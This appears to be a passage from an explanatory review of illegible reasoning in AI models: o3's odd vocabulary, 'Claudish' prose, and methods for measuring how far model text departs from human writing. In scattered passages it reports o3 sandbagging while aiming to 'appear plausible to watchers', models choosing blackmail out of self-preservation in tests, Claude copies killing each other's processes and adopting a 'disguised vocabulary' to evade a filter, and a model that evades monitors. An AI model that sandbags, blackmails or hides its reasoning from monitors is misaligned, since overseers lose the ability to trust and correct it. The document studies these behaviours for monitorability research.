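No sample from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The problems GPT-4o listed for those three were mild, such as repetitive explanations and confusing chemical notation.

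The accuracy figures help show which host had the fault. Both hosts seem to have used a compressed version of R1 that stores its numbers in 8 bits, so compression doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so neither host can be compared with the original. With about 300 samples per host, the small rise in fully correct answers could be due to chance, but the fall in wrong answers probably isn't.

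The difference was larger where Targon's reasoning was least legible. On questions with an average illegibility of 7 or more in Jose's data, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Choosing questions on which Targon's run went badly may explain some of this gap, since a fresh run on any host would probably have gone better. Even so, these results give little reason to think the gibberish reflects better reasoning.

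Jose found that the models became perfectly coherent again in their answers. This is harder to explain by hosting, because according to nostalgebraist, a badly configured server garbles R1's answers as well as its reasoning. But answers are much shorter than chains of thought, so there may have been less chance for errors to appear.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, so the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said the right precaution would have been to test how well R1 performed on each host instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. The results for Qwen models may depend less on the host, though Jose wasn't confident about this.

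Jose still thinks the cut-off experiment and the comparison of 100 answers per question are some evidence that models use illegible text. Jose also objected to part of nostalgebraist's argument, saying that R1's better results on Novita show only that clear reasoning helps more than illegible reasoning, and that illegible reasoning might still help more than none.

nostalgebraist agreed, having meant only that the gibberish was no help compared with legible reasoning. nostalgebraist suspects that R1 would have done about as well if it had stopped when the gibberish began, but called this a hunch and didn't test it. The 53% fall in accuracy is therefore still unexplained, and it needs repeating on hosts that run the models properly.

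### What the grader counts as illegible

Both runs relied on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be unreliable. Jose had heard from others that the grader gave some chains of thought bad scores for being hard to follow, even though they made sense. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar trouble with using one language model to judge another's legibility. Scores varied between graders and could depend on things like Chinese words, even where the words made sense in context. The paper also reports difficulty in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models at all.

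The same researcher also gave QwQ a complete chain of thought that it had written earlier, had it answer the question several times, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. Less legible chains led to more correct answers. But the effect disappeared after accounting for length, so the advantage probably came from longer reasoning and not from the strange text. The report is brief and informal, but it shows that an analysis that ignores length could easily credit gibberish with the benefits of longer reasoning.

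Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also use a language model as the grader. A single score can mix up whether a person can follow the reasoning with whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer, so they measure the two separately. They checked the grader on chains of thought they had deliberately made worse. Several leading models scored well on both measures.

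The second measure may be more useful for judging whether the strange words help the model reason. If a chain of thought is missing a step exactly where "illusions parted" appears, the model may have done that step while writing those words, or it may have skipped it.

### Can o3 read its own words?

Outsiders can't edit o3's reasoning, so they have tried putting its odd words into their prompts. One user asked o3 to create a sudoku puzzle and included "marinade disclaim illusions" and similar phrases in the request. o3 designed the puzzle and didn't mention the phrases. When the user included "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 remarked on the phrase and guessed that it was a stylistic choice.

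The user suggested that o3 treats its odd words as meaningless padding that slightly shifts its internal state. If "marinade" appears thousands of times in a model's own reasoning and rarely makes a difference, the model might well learn to ignore it.

But the result didn't replicate well when a second tester tried it. Given the same "glitch" prompt, o3 wrote only about using fewer starting digits "for a more glitchy feel". The tester also tried close synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions". o3 mentioned them once, briefly, and misread them as a request to avoid references. A glitch-themed sudoku is also easier to imagine than one about disclaiming, so the random words were not a neutral comparison. Since ChatGPT shows only a summary of o3's reasoning, the model may have commented on its own words in text that the testers never saw.

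nostalgebraist tried asking o3 directly, with a request to think about "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" until it had worked the phrase out. o3 treated it as a puzzle. It counted letters and turned the counts back into letters, then replaced the words with synonyms such as "soak" and "mirages" and looked for a message in their initials. Then it fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word string of odd words 14 times. It finally wrote "Stop. Let's think simpler" and tried shifting the initials of the original words along the alphabet. At no point did it connect the phrase with what it had just been writing.

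nostalgebraist thinks o3 is as baffled by these words as people are, but doesn't consider the evidence very strong. Schoen objects that it says little about whether the words work. OpenAI trains its models to treat a user's message and their own private reasoning as separate channels, and a word might have an effect in one that it doesn't have in the other.

The loop is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because o3 wrote it in its reasoning while analysing the same words. Still, it's possible to use something without being able to explain it. Most English speakers put adjectives in the right order but can't state the rule. The tests are decent evidence that o3 can't consult definitions of its odd words, but the words could still affect its calculations in a way it can't describe.

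### Loops and single words

Schoen considers it almost certainly true that long repetitions of the same words are probably useless, but certainly false that every use of the odd vocabulary is useless. People often argue about these two claims as if they were one.

The loops were far rarer in o3 before its safety training, so o3 had already learned most of its skill at mathematics and programming without them. This supports the claim that they are useless, as does their repetitive content. Writing one string 14 times gives a model extra passes through its layers, but nostalgebraist says that if this helps at all, it does so very inefficiently.

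The case that single words carry meaning is strongest where a word has a clear place in its sentence. o3 wrote that a developer's instruction "overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank" it. A person might have written "overrides", but the meaning is plain. Without the word "watchers" in o3's plan to "appear plausible to watchers", a reader couldn't tell who had to be fooled. Schoen thinks removing "Myself" or "Redwood" from such passages would obviously be a bad idea.

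Readers of the published passages noticed that o3 changes the form of some odd words to fit the sentence, as one would expect if the words had a meaning. For example, it writes both "overshadow" and "overshadows", and both "disclaim" and "disclaimers". The readers found no such variation for "marinade" or "illusions", which might therefore be padding. This isn't conclusive, because "overshadow" and "overshadows" are separate tokens, and o3 could use one normally and the other as filler. The model also wrote "They may test overshadow", where "overshadow" takes the place of a noun that a reader can't identify.

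Padding doesn't fully explain "marinade" either. Most of its uses in the sandbagging reasoning came in one fixed phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". The user who had suggested the padding idea gave this as a reason to doubt it, since there would be no reason for interchangeable filler words to keep appearing in the same order. But a fixed phrase is what one would expect from a loop.

nostalgebraist agrees that some uses look opaque but useful and that simply deleting the vocabulary would probably make o3 worse. The remaining disagreement is about what this means. o3 often moves from a sentence that nearly makes sense into a loop and out again, which nostalgebraist takes as a sign of untidy training. Schoen suspects that the words began by accident and that later training found uses for some of them, with meanings that vary from one context to another.

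Schoen's distinction seems right, but it leaves out words that are too scattered to be loops and too vague to translate, such as "vantage" and "parted" in o3's chemistry reasoning. A removal test would be most informative for these words.

### Why removal tests are hard to read

If deleting every "vantage" from o3's reasoning lowers its accuracy, the word may have been useful. But the accuracy may also have fallen only because the edited text is unlike anything o3 saw in training, where "vantage" was always nearby. Jose raised this problem before publishing the 2025 study and thought the two effects would be hard to separate.

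In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how well models recover when their ordinary reasoning is disrupted. They took correct chains of thought from nine open models, altered them at five different points, and let each model continue eight times. In one version they filled a step with random characters until it was unreadable. In another they replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered. One model was given a passage about slavery while working on a problem about a two-digit number. It wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the passage was irrelevant, and carried on with the problem.

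Of the seven changes, a paraphrase that kept the meaning lowered accuracy most consistently. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in about 15% of sentences in the original reasoning and 7% after paraphrasing. The models then continued in the paraphrase's confident style and often stopped early. The comparison isn't quite even, because the paraphrase rewrote all the reasoning up to that point while the other changes affected a single step. But it shows that changing only the style of the reasoning can lower accuracy.

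These results also suggest how Jose's 53% could arise even if the gibberish was useless. A model that can recover from random characters can presumably recover from its own nonsense. If it wrote ten lines of nonsense and then solved the problem, cutting the text off at the first of those lines would also remove the solution.

A gentler method is to make certain words less probable while the model writes, so that it generates other words instead. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) did this with "wait", "hmm", "however" and a few other common words. Accuracy on MATH500 barely changed, and responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter.

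That seems to conflict with von Recum and colleagues' finding about doubt. They also found that when they replaced an early step on logic puzzles with the start of unrelated reasoning, adding "Wait" right afterwards raised by about 20 percentage points the share of problems that models usually solved. After most other changes, the gain was at most a few points. A word can apparently be unnecessary most of the time but important when the model has gone wrong. If "vantage" works like that, its average effect on accuracy would look tiny.

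Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a method that avoids most of these problems. They have the model rewrite everything from a given sentence onward 100 times, then compare the outcomes when it writes a similar sentence with the outcomes when it doesn't. Every continuation is text the model might have produced. In tests of whether a model would resort to blackmail, sentences inserted by hand had little effect on the decision, while sentences with the same meaning that the model generated itself had much larger effects. Deleting an odd word by hand could therefore make it look less important than it is.

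Models also tend to state an idea later if it doesn't appear at first, so Macar and colleagues keep resampling until it stays out of the whole text. They then use KL divergence to measure how far the final decisions shift. For sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", the shift was only 0.001 to 0.003. If the choice were between two equally likely actions, that would be a change of two to four percentage points. These sentences are readable and sound important, but they had little effect on the decisions. So even a clear meaning for "watchers" wouldn't prove that the word affects what the model decides.

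*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens can play an important part in producing an answer without faithfully explaining how the model reached it. If so, the word "vantage" could affect o3's answer even if it had no translation into ordinary English.

Applying the method to o3 would mean returning to the point just before a "vantage" and comparing continuations with and without the word. Detecting a difference of two percentage points in accuracy would take roughly 5,000 continuations of each kind. Requiring the word to be absent from the rest of the text would also bias the comparison. If o3 writes "vantage" more when it is stuck, the continuations without the word will mostly be those in which o3 never got stuck, and the word will look harmful even if it has no effect.

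A developer could also let the model adapt by briefly continuing o3's training with a penalty for the odd words. If accuracy dropped at first but soon recovered, with reasoning of about the same length, the drop would have come from unfamiliarity and the words would be replaceable. A lasting drop in accuracy would suggest that the words had done something ordinary English couldn't easily do. Jose warns that this kind of pressure can also make reasoning look more legible without making it more meaningful, so the developer would have to check that the new words made sense.

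For now, only OpenAI can run these experiments on o3, because the company's public interface doesn't let users change the probability of particular tokens in its reasoning models. Other researchers could use gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify, but Schoen and colleagues looked for the odd vocabulary there and didn't find it.

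## Has the odd language reached the prose that users read?

Users see very little of o3's odd vocabulary, which appears mostly in its hidden reasoning. In 2026, however, many people began to complain about the text models write for them, especially messages from coding agents. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, a model reads, edits and tests software largely on its own and then reports what it did. People nicknamed the style "Claudish".

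Claudish has nothing as baffling as "illusions marinade". Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a popular Claudish-to-English translator, describes it in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* as compact technical vocabulary packed into very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships. In Claudish, anything that something else depends on is "load-bearing", like a wall that holds up a building. One step is "gated on" another if it can't happen until the other is done. A "seam" is a boundary between parts of a program. Programmers used that word long before Claude existed, and Michael Feathers defined it in his 2004 book on old code as a place where you can change a program's behaviour without editing the code there.

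Each of these words is easy to learn. Whole sentences are harder:

| Original | Plain English |
|---|---|
| "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." | Only owners can merge. |
| "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | I checked that every test of the program's behaviour fails on the original code. |
| "is_file() swallows that and returns False" | The is_file() check ignores that problem and reports that there is no such file. |

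Sullivan and Koller took the first example and its translation from Deng's translator. "Merge" and "land" both mean adding finished code to the shared version of a program, so a reader who doesn't know this may look for a difference between them. Clark and colleagues give the other two sentences as examples of recent models' writing. Claude Opus 5 used the phrase about red tests four times in one conversation. Programmers call a failing test red, and a new test should fail on the old code if it detects the bug.

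Some users now instruct their agents to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English designed for maintenance manuals. Others learn Claudish. Deng recommends this because someone who knows it doesn't have to keep asking the agent to explain itself. Deng also admits to now describing things as "byte-identical" or "[something]-gated" in conversation.

### Is Claudish really harder to read?

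Clark and colleagues looked for grammatical features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty, because people who complain about Claudish might just be unfamiliar with programming. They collected chats on ten topics, coding sessions on five public programs, and essays on school assignments. Nine of their 14 models were recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers, and the other five were small open models.

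The researchers counted verbs made from nouns, as when Claude Fable 5 told a user to "calendar it", and stacks of three or more nouns. They also counted lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail", and pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a reference collection of human text.

All nine recent models used more of these inanimate subjects, and more rare word sequences, than people did. In conversation, most of them also strung nouns together more often and more often left out the optional "that" in phrases like "the house that the contractors built".

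The comparison with human conversation is rough because Clark and colleagues used film and television subtitles to represent it. Film characters rarely explain anything at length, so a careful human expert's answer might also contain more noun stacks than subtitles do.

A second comparison avoids this problem. Clark and colleagues used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have said the same thing more plainly. Rare word pairs, verbs made from nouns and inanimate subjects mostly became less common in the recent models' text. Translation would make almost any writing a little plainer, but the effects were small or absent for the Llama models and the Olmo base model, so translation can't explain all of the change.

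Clark and colleagues found that recent models favour constructions that slow readers down in other experiments. But they didn't ask anyone to read the models' texts, so they couldn't measure how much harder Claudish is to understand. They also studied only English and used few starting prompts.

### Private jargon in Claude's training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a much stranger style in their reasoning. The two are the same underlying model, which Anthropic released as Fable 5 with extra safeguards and as Mythos 5 without some of them. Anthropic used older Claude models to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from most of the reinforcement learning, and researchers read many of the summaries and the transcripts behind them.

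Anthropic found illegible reasoning in a few training environments, during long rollouts in which the model "starts using invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis". The model "typically switches back to a more normal register" shortly before it uses a tool or answers a person. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the model fails to switch back.

The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model would begin the puzzle in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning the language gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic's example joins nearly all the words with hyphens and contains rows of skull emojis, "J♦-THE-NEW-CANCER", the German swear word "verdammt" and a final "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH". DeepSeek V3.2's phrasing also became more clipped as it worked through a logic puzzle, but it stayed closer to ordinary prose.

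A reader can decode parts of this passage. The puzzle seems to be a version of FreeCell, a game in which a player moves cards between eight columns and can set cards aside in a few holding cells. "K♣→t2" probably moves the king of clubs to the second column, and "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL" probably means that those three cards fill all the cells. In FreeCell, the number of cards a player can move together is normally one more than the number of empty cells. The model correctly gives this limit as 1 when the cells are full, so at least some of the jargon keeps track of the game.

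*Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a short commentary on the passage, tentatively calls it compression rather than a language, partly because the model returns to intelligible language when it presents its findings. That seems right for the card notation, but it doesn't explain the skulls or the swearing, which add tokens and give no information about where the cards are. The hyphens probably don't save tokens either, since a typical model's vocabulary includes common words with the preceding space already attached.

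Milder forms were more widespread. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as generally somewhat denser than that of earlier models, usually because it is telegraphic or full of jargon, and in rare cases as almost illegible. In about 2,900 simulated test sessions, another Claude model judged how often the reasoning was unlike a human's and hard to follow. Mythos 5 did clearly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6. One published excerpt has the Chinese word 证明 ("prove") in the middle of an English sentence about a backup file.

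Mythos 5 was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning, even though its reasoning was less legible, so the odd style doesn't seem to have helped it hide them in general. Some copies of the model did deliberately try to disguise their reasoning once, in a faulty setup where several copies shared a workspace and kept shutting down each other's processes. They wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

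The same system card also contains Anthropic's clearest acknowledgement of a problem with the prose that people read. Company staff and outside testers who tried early versions complained of "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" and said the model gave less unprompted explanation of its work. Anthropic notes that not all of the feedback in this part of the card agrees with its own measurements, but doesn't say whether this complaint does.

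### Clearer prose, and harder monitoring

Later Claude models seem to write more clearly for users. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, used difficult features less than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, though the 95% confidence intervals were fully separate in only eight of these.

An unrelated analysis by the marketing agency Graphite is consistent with this. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Graphite compared articles by people and by ten models on 9,974 matched topics. Graphite scored how much each model's overall word use differed from people's. The score fell 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did. This count shows how recognizable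 the writing is, not how difficult it is, because a model can overuse a clear phrase.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that testers found the new models clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models. A company's launch announcement is weak evidence on its own, but this one fits the measurements of Opus 5.5. The testers' finding concerns how the models communicate with people, so their private reasoning could have stayed as dense as before.

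OpenAI's recent warnings are about how well its models' reasoning can be monitored, not about odd language in the prose users read. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models. This needn't mean stranger wording, since fluent reasoning can also give a monitor little useful information.

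OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors, largely in tests where it was told to try. The company saw no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, and thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. None of this suggests that Astra has developed odd vocabulary like o3's.

### Where does the style come from?

Deng looked up the words and found that many are ordinary engineering jargon. Deng adds that Claude can draw on precise terms from many fields at once, which no one person could easily do. A reader may therefore know half the terms in a sentence but not the rest.

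Jargon doesn't fully explain the style. Clark and colleagues compared the coding sessions with posts on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where programmers use plenty of jargon, and the models still used rare word sequences more often. Notes between colleagues would be a fairer comparison, because programmers may write more tersely in them than in public answers. But programming jargon can't explain odd phrasing in chat, such as a conversation that "eats its own tail."

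Another explanation is that training pushes models to express more in fewer tokens. In an experiment by Clark and colleagues, a length penalty made a small model drop optional words. The recent models' preference for "the house the contractors built" over "the house that the contractors built" looks like the same effect. Clark and colleagues think the pressure more likely comes from outcome-based training than from human ratings, because earlier research found that human raters tend to favor longer answers.

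Nobody has shown that this happened to Claude, and some Claudish isn't short. The sentence about owners and merging uses seven words where the translator uses four. Training could still favour a terse style as a whole, including parts that save nothing, like DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations.

Many users suspect that models' style of reasoning is leaking into their answers. The best evidence comes from Olmo, a family of open models. The round-trip effects that Clark and colleagues measured were larger in Olmo's chat version than in its base model, and larger still in its reasoning version, where they matched those of the leading companies' models. Something in the reasoning version's training evidently affected its answers. The cause may be the reasoning itself, or the versions may have learned to imitate different examples.

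The evidence from Mythos 5 is more ambiguous. Its reasoning became denser and testers complained about dense answers, as one would expect if the reasoning style leaks into answers. But the model typically dropped its most extreme jargon before addressing anyone, so it had learned to keep at least two styles separate. Milder habits, such as missing words and unexplained abbreviations, might therefore carry over without the most extreme jargon. Anthropic had earlier disclosed an influence in the other direction, where training on answers made the reasoning more polished. Both could happen in the same model.

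The idea that Claudish comes from text written by and for other agents is mostly conjecture. Anthropic confirms that the training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included synthetic text from other models, but doesn't say how much of it was notes between agents. An agent writing to another copy of itself has no reason to explain a term they both know. A model trained on many such notes might also leave terms unexplained when it writes to people.

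Some informal evidence suggests that the style can spread through training data. cmart (2026) notes in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* that models trained partly on Claude's output, such as Kimi K3, sound like it. But Jadhav (2026) observes in *Claudialect* that Claude Code's verbal habits tend to disappear with the next release. In July 2025, for example, it replied "You're absolutely right!" to a user who had only typed "Yes please". If each model inherited its predecessor's style, such phrases should last longer, as OpenAI's goblins did. Anthropic may have filtered them out after users complained.

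People or models that grade answers might also have rewarded the style directly. cmart doubts that millions of small human preferences could have produced it, because centuries of writers competing for readers didn't produce anything similar. That argument is less convincing for coding agents, whose graders may care more about whether a report sounds thorough than whether it is pleasant to read. Anthropic found a small effect of this kind in Mythos 5. Its internal state sometimes reflects the possibility that it is being graded, almost always without any mention in its text, and this makes it more likely to stress that it is following instructions. The finding could help explain insistent phrases like "verified red against the original", but not the use of "seam".

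Olmo would be a good model for testing these explanations, because its developers publish its training data and many intermediate versions. Researchers could count the difficult features in the reasoning and in the answers separately at each stage. If the style spreads from the reasoning to the answers, the features should become common in the reasoning first. Repeating the fine-tuning without text from other models would show how much of the style Olmo had inherited from them.

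## Has the text left the distribution of human writing?

o3's "illusions marinade" and the "load-bearing" style of recent coding agents both look unlike ordinary human writing, but a text can depart from human writing in several ways. It can use words far more or less often than people do. It can contain sequences that a base model, which approximates the human-text distribution, finds very improbable. It can use familiar words with new meanings. It can also take steps of reasoning that no human text contains, perhaps in ordinary prose.

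| Kind of departure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | o3's "marinade" | Count words |
| Improbable sequences | "illusions parted illusions overshadow" | Score the text with a base model |
| New meanings | "aggregator" for a grader | Read many uses in context |
| New reasoning steps | A proof of an open problem | Search the training text for the step |

A model can depart from human writing in one of these ways without the others, so evidence about one is often weak evidence about the rest.

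### How far one word can move a model

Suppose, for illustration, that people write "marinade" once in every million tokens. A model that writes it 8,344 times as often, o3's ratio on science questions, uses it for 0.83% of its tokens. The word's contribution to the KL divergence of the model from human text is its share of the model's tokens times the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is 0.00834 × ln 8,344, or about 0.075 nats per token. The model uses other words slightly less often as a result, which subtracts 0.008 and leaves 0.067.

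A KL divergence of 0.067 nats per token is large for a single word. KL divergence measures how quickly someone who knew both sets of word frequencies could tell the model's text from human text. Over 1,000 tokens, it adds up to 67 nats, which typically means odds of about 10<sup>29</sup> to one that the model wrote the text, even though about 992 of those tokens could be ordinary English.

Missing articles matter much less by this measure. If "the" makes up 5% of people's words and only 2% of a model's, the divergence is 0.012 nats per token. But Sullivan and Koller average over what people write instead of what the model writes, and their version ranks the two habits the other way round:

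| Habit | Averaged over the model's text | Averaged over human text |
|---|---|---|
| "Marinade" rises from one in a million to 0.83% | 0.067 | 0.008 |
| "The" falls from 5% to 2% | 0.012 | 0.016 |

A model that avoids "the" has become worse at producing typical human text, because people use the word constantly, while a model that adds "marinade" has lost very little of that ability. Which habit looks like the larger departure from human writing therefore depends on the direction of the comparison.

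Whether a model's text has left the human distribution also depends on which human text it is compared with. The o3 counts used general web text, whereas Sullivan and Koller allow the human distribution to depend on the task, such as mathematical reasoning. The missing articles might not be a departure if the comparison is with people's hurried notes. But it is hard to think of any human writing about physics in which o3's use of "marinade" would be normal, so the evidence that o3's word frequencies have departed from those of human writing is very strong.

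### Scoring the reasoning with a base model

Word counts ignore order, so they can't show whether a whole passage is improbable. The usual score for this is perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average penalty per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln P(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>) )

Here x is the question, T is the number of tokens and y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and 2 means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a coin toss.

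*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this score to compare the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of two AIME 2024 problems, and the base model scored them all. The trained model's responses resembled the lower-perplexity part of the base model's own, which is the text the base model was already most likely to write, but two problems are a very small sample.

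In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked the same score during training on a larger set of maths problems. As training went on, the model's text became more probable under the base model, while the base model's own responses, even correct ones, became less probable under the trained model. Training was concentrating the model's output on what the base model was already most likely to write.

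In one case, reinforcement learning favoured ordinary language. Qwen's maths models solve some problems with program code and others in words, and code became steadily rarer during training. Words had worked better on the training problems. The model even stopped using code on a test set called Minerva, where code had initially been more accurate.

This kind of narrowing can count as a small or an enormous departure from human writing, depending on how it is measured. Suppose a model keeps the likelier half of what people write and never produces the rest. Every sentence it writes could still be ordinary. Its divergence from human writing is only 0.69 nats when averaged over the model's text, but infinite when averaged over human text.

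A high perplexity doesn't always mean that a text is unlike human writing, either. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured the perplexity of reasoning by R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs. On AIME 2024 problems that the small model couldn't solve before or after further reinforcement learning, R1's reasoning had a perplexity of 1.82 and Claude's had 8.76 before that training, and 2.20 and 14.91 after it. Claude's reasoning is usually readable English, so its high perplexity probably reflects mainly how its writing differs from R1's.

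Perplexity is also poor at detecting a verbal habit because it averages over all tokens. If a base model gave "marinade" a one-in-a-million chance every time, each use would have a surprisal of 13.8 nats. If the word made up 0.83% of tokens, those uses would raise the perplexity of the whole text by about 12%, for example from 1.24 to 1.39. In Wu and colleagues' results, the perplexity of R1's reasoning differed by the same amount between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, on problems that only the starting model had solved.

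A loop can make strange text look even more normal, because each repetition makes the next easier to predict. Suppose a strange four-token phrase has a surprisal of 10 nats per token the first time and 0.1 nats per token in each of 99 repetitions. The perplexity over all 400 tokens is then only 1.22.

These studies are good evidence that reinforcement learning on maths problems can keep a small model's text close to what its base model would write. They don't show whether o3's text has stayed close, and nobody seems to have published base-model scores for the model's odd passages. A useful study would report the score of every token instead of an average, and score people's private notes the same way for comparison.

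### How many choices does training change?

*Sparse but Critical* comes closest to this for other models. It compared next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and found that most barely changed. It also tested whether the few large changes explained the gain in accuracy. One version of the model wrote a solution, and its choice of token was replaced with the other version's only where their probabilities differed substantially.

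For the version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with tighter constraints, about 38 substitutions per response, or 4% of the tokens, raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to the trained model's 25%. In the other direction, about 29 of the base model's tokens were enough to bring the trained model back down to 8%. The version trained without a KL penalty had learned more, and its gain needed more substitutions:

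| Trained version | Writer of most of the text | Tokens substituted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter constraints | Base model | 3.9% | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| Tighter constraints | Trained model | 5% | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| No KL penalty | Base model | 7.8% | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| No KL penalty | Trained model | 10.1% | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

Many of the substitutes looked interchangeable to a human reader but changed the outcome of the solution. Wording can therefore affect the model's output even when a person sees no meaningful difference.

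Training could produce a vocabulary like o3's while changing only a small share of tokens. At 0.83% of tokens, "marinade" would appear about eight times in every 1,000, while even the more constrained version of Qwen changed noticeably at up to 20 positions in every 1,000. But where the trained and base models differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. "Marinade" would almost never be among a base model's top three in a physics problem, so the changes in these runs were mostly of a different kind from the one behind o3's habit.

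### Does training sharpen old abilities or create new ones?

If training only makes the base model's solutions more frequent, the trained model doesn't need new reasoning steps. Researchers usually test for new abilities with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve even with many attempts.

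Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

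Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning only being able to reinforce solutions the model samples. Solutions that are already common get most of the reinforcement, and learning them can make rarer correct solutions to other problems less likely. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its average accuracy on AIME 2025 hardly changed (0.32% to 0.38%), but the share of problems it solved when given many attempts fell from 48% to 25%.

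That 48% overstates what the model could do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,000 times on each problem would get 63% of the problems right at least once. Some of the fall may therefore be a loss of lucky guesses. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on AIME 2024 problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result, though it makes the size of the loss uncertain.

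ProRL, a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues, became the main evidence on the other side. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the gains beyond the starting model's reach came in particular from two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

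Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, retested its models with up to thousands of attempts per question. The later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt and the starting model only 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. So most of ProRL's improvement came from solving problems more reliably, though it also found a few solutions that the starting model could not find in a practical number of attempts.

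The loss of old solutions during reinforcement learning may be avoidable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable, so the total hid the gains. Training only on the problems with the lowest initial success rates raised the share solved within 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests. Nguyen and colleagues also got broader coverage by leaving out problems that the model's most probable answer already solved, and by adding a penalty for forgetting earlier responses.

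Sun and colleagues wanted problems that no model could have seen in its training text, so they invented a programming language based on the mechanics of Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots. On one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every problem in 128 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. They first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate suddenly climbed to almost 100%. Partial credit was essential, so this shows what reinforcement learning can do with a helpful reward, but not what it usually does with a plain right-or-wrong one.

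The best evidence for reasoning steps that no training text contains comes from a model whose entire training text is known. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a language with rules for replacing strings of letters. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". They trained a small model from scratch on text that applied one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one by one took too many tokens.

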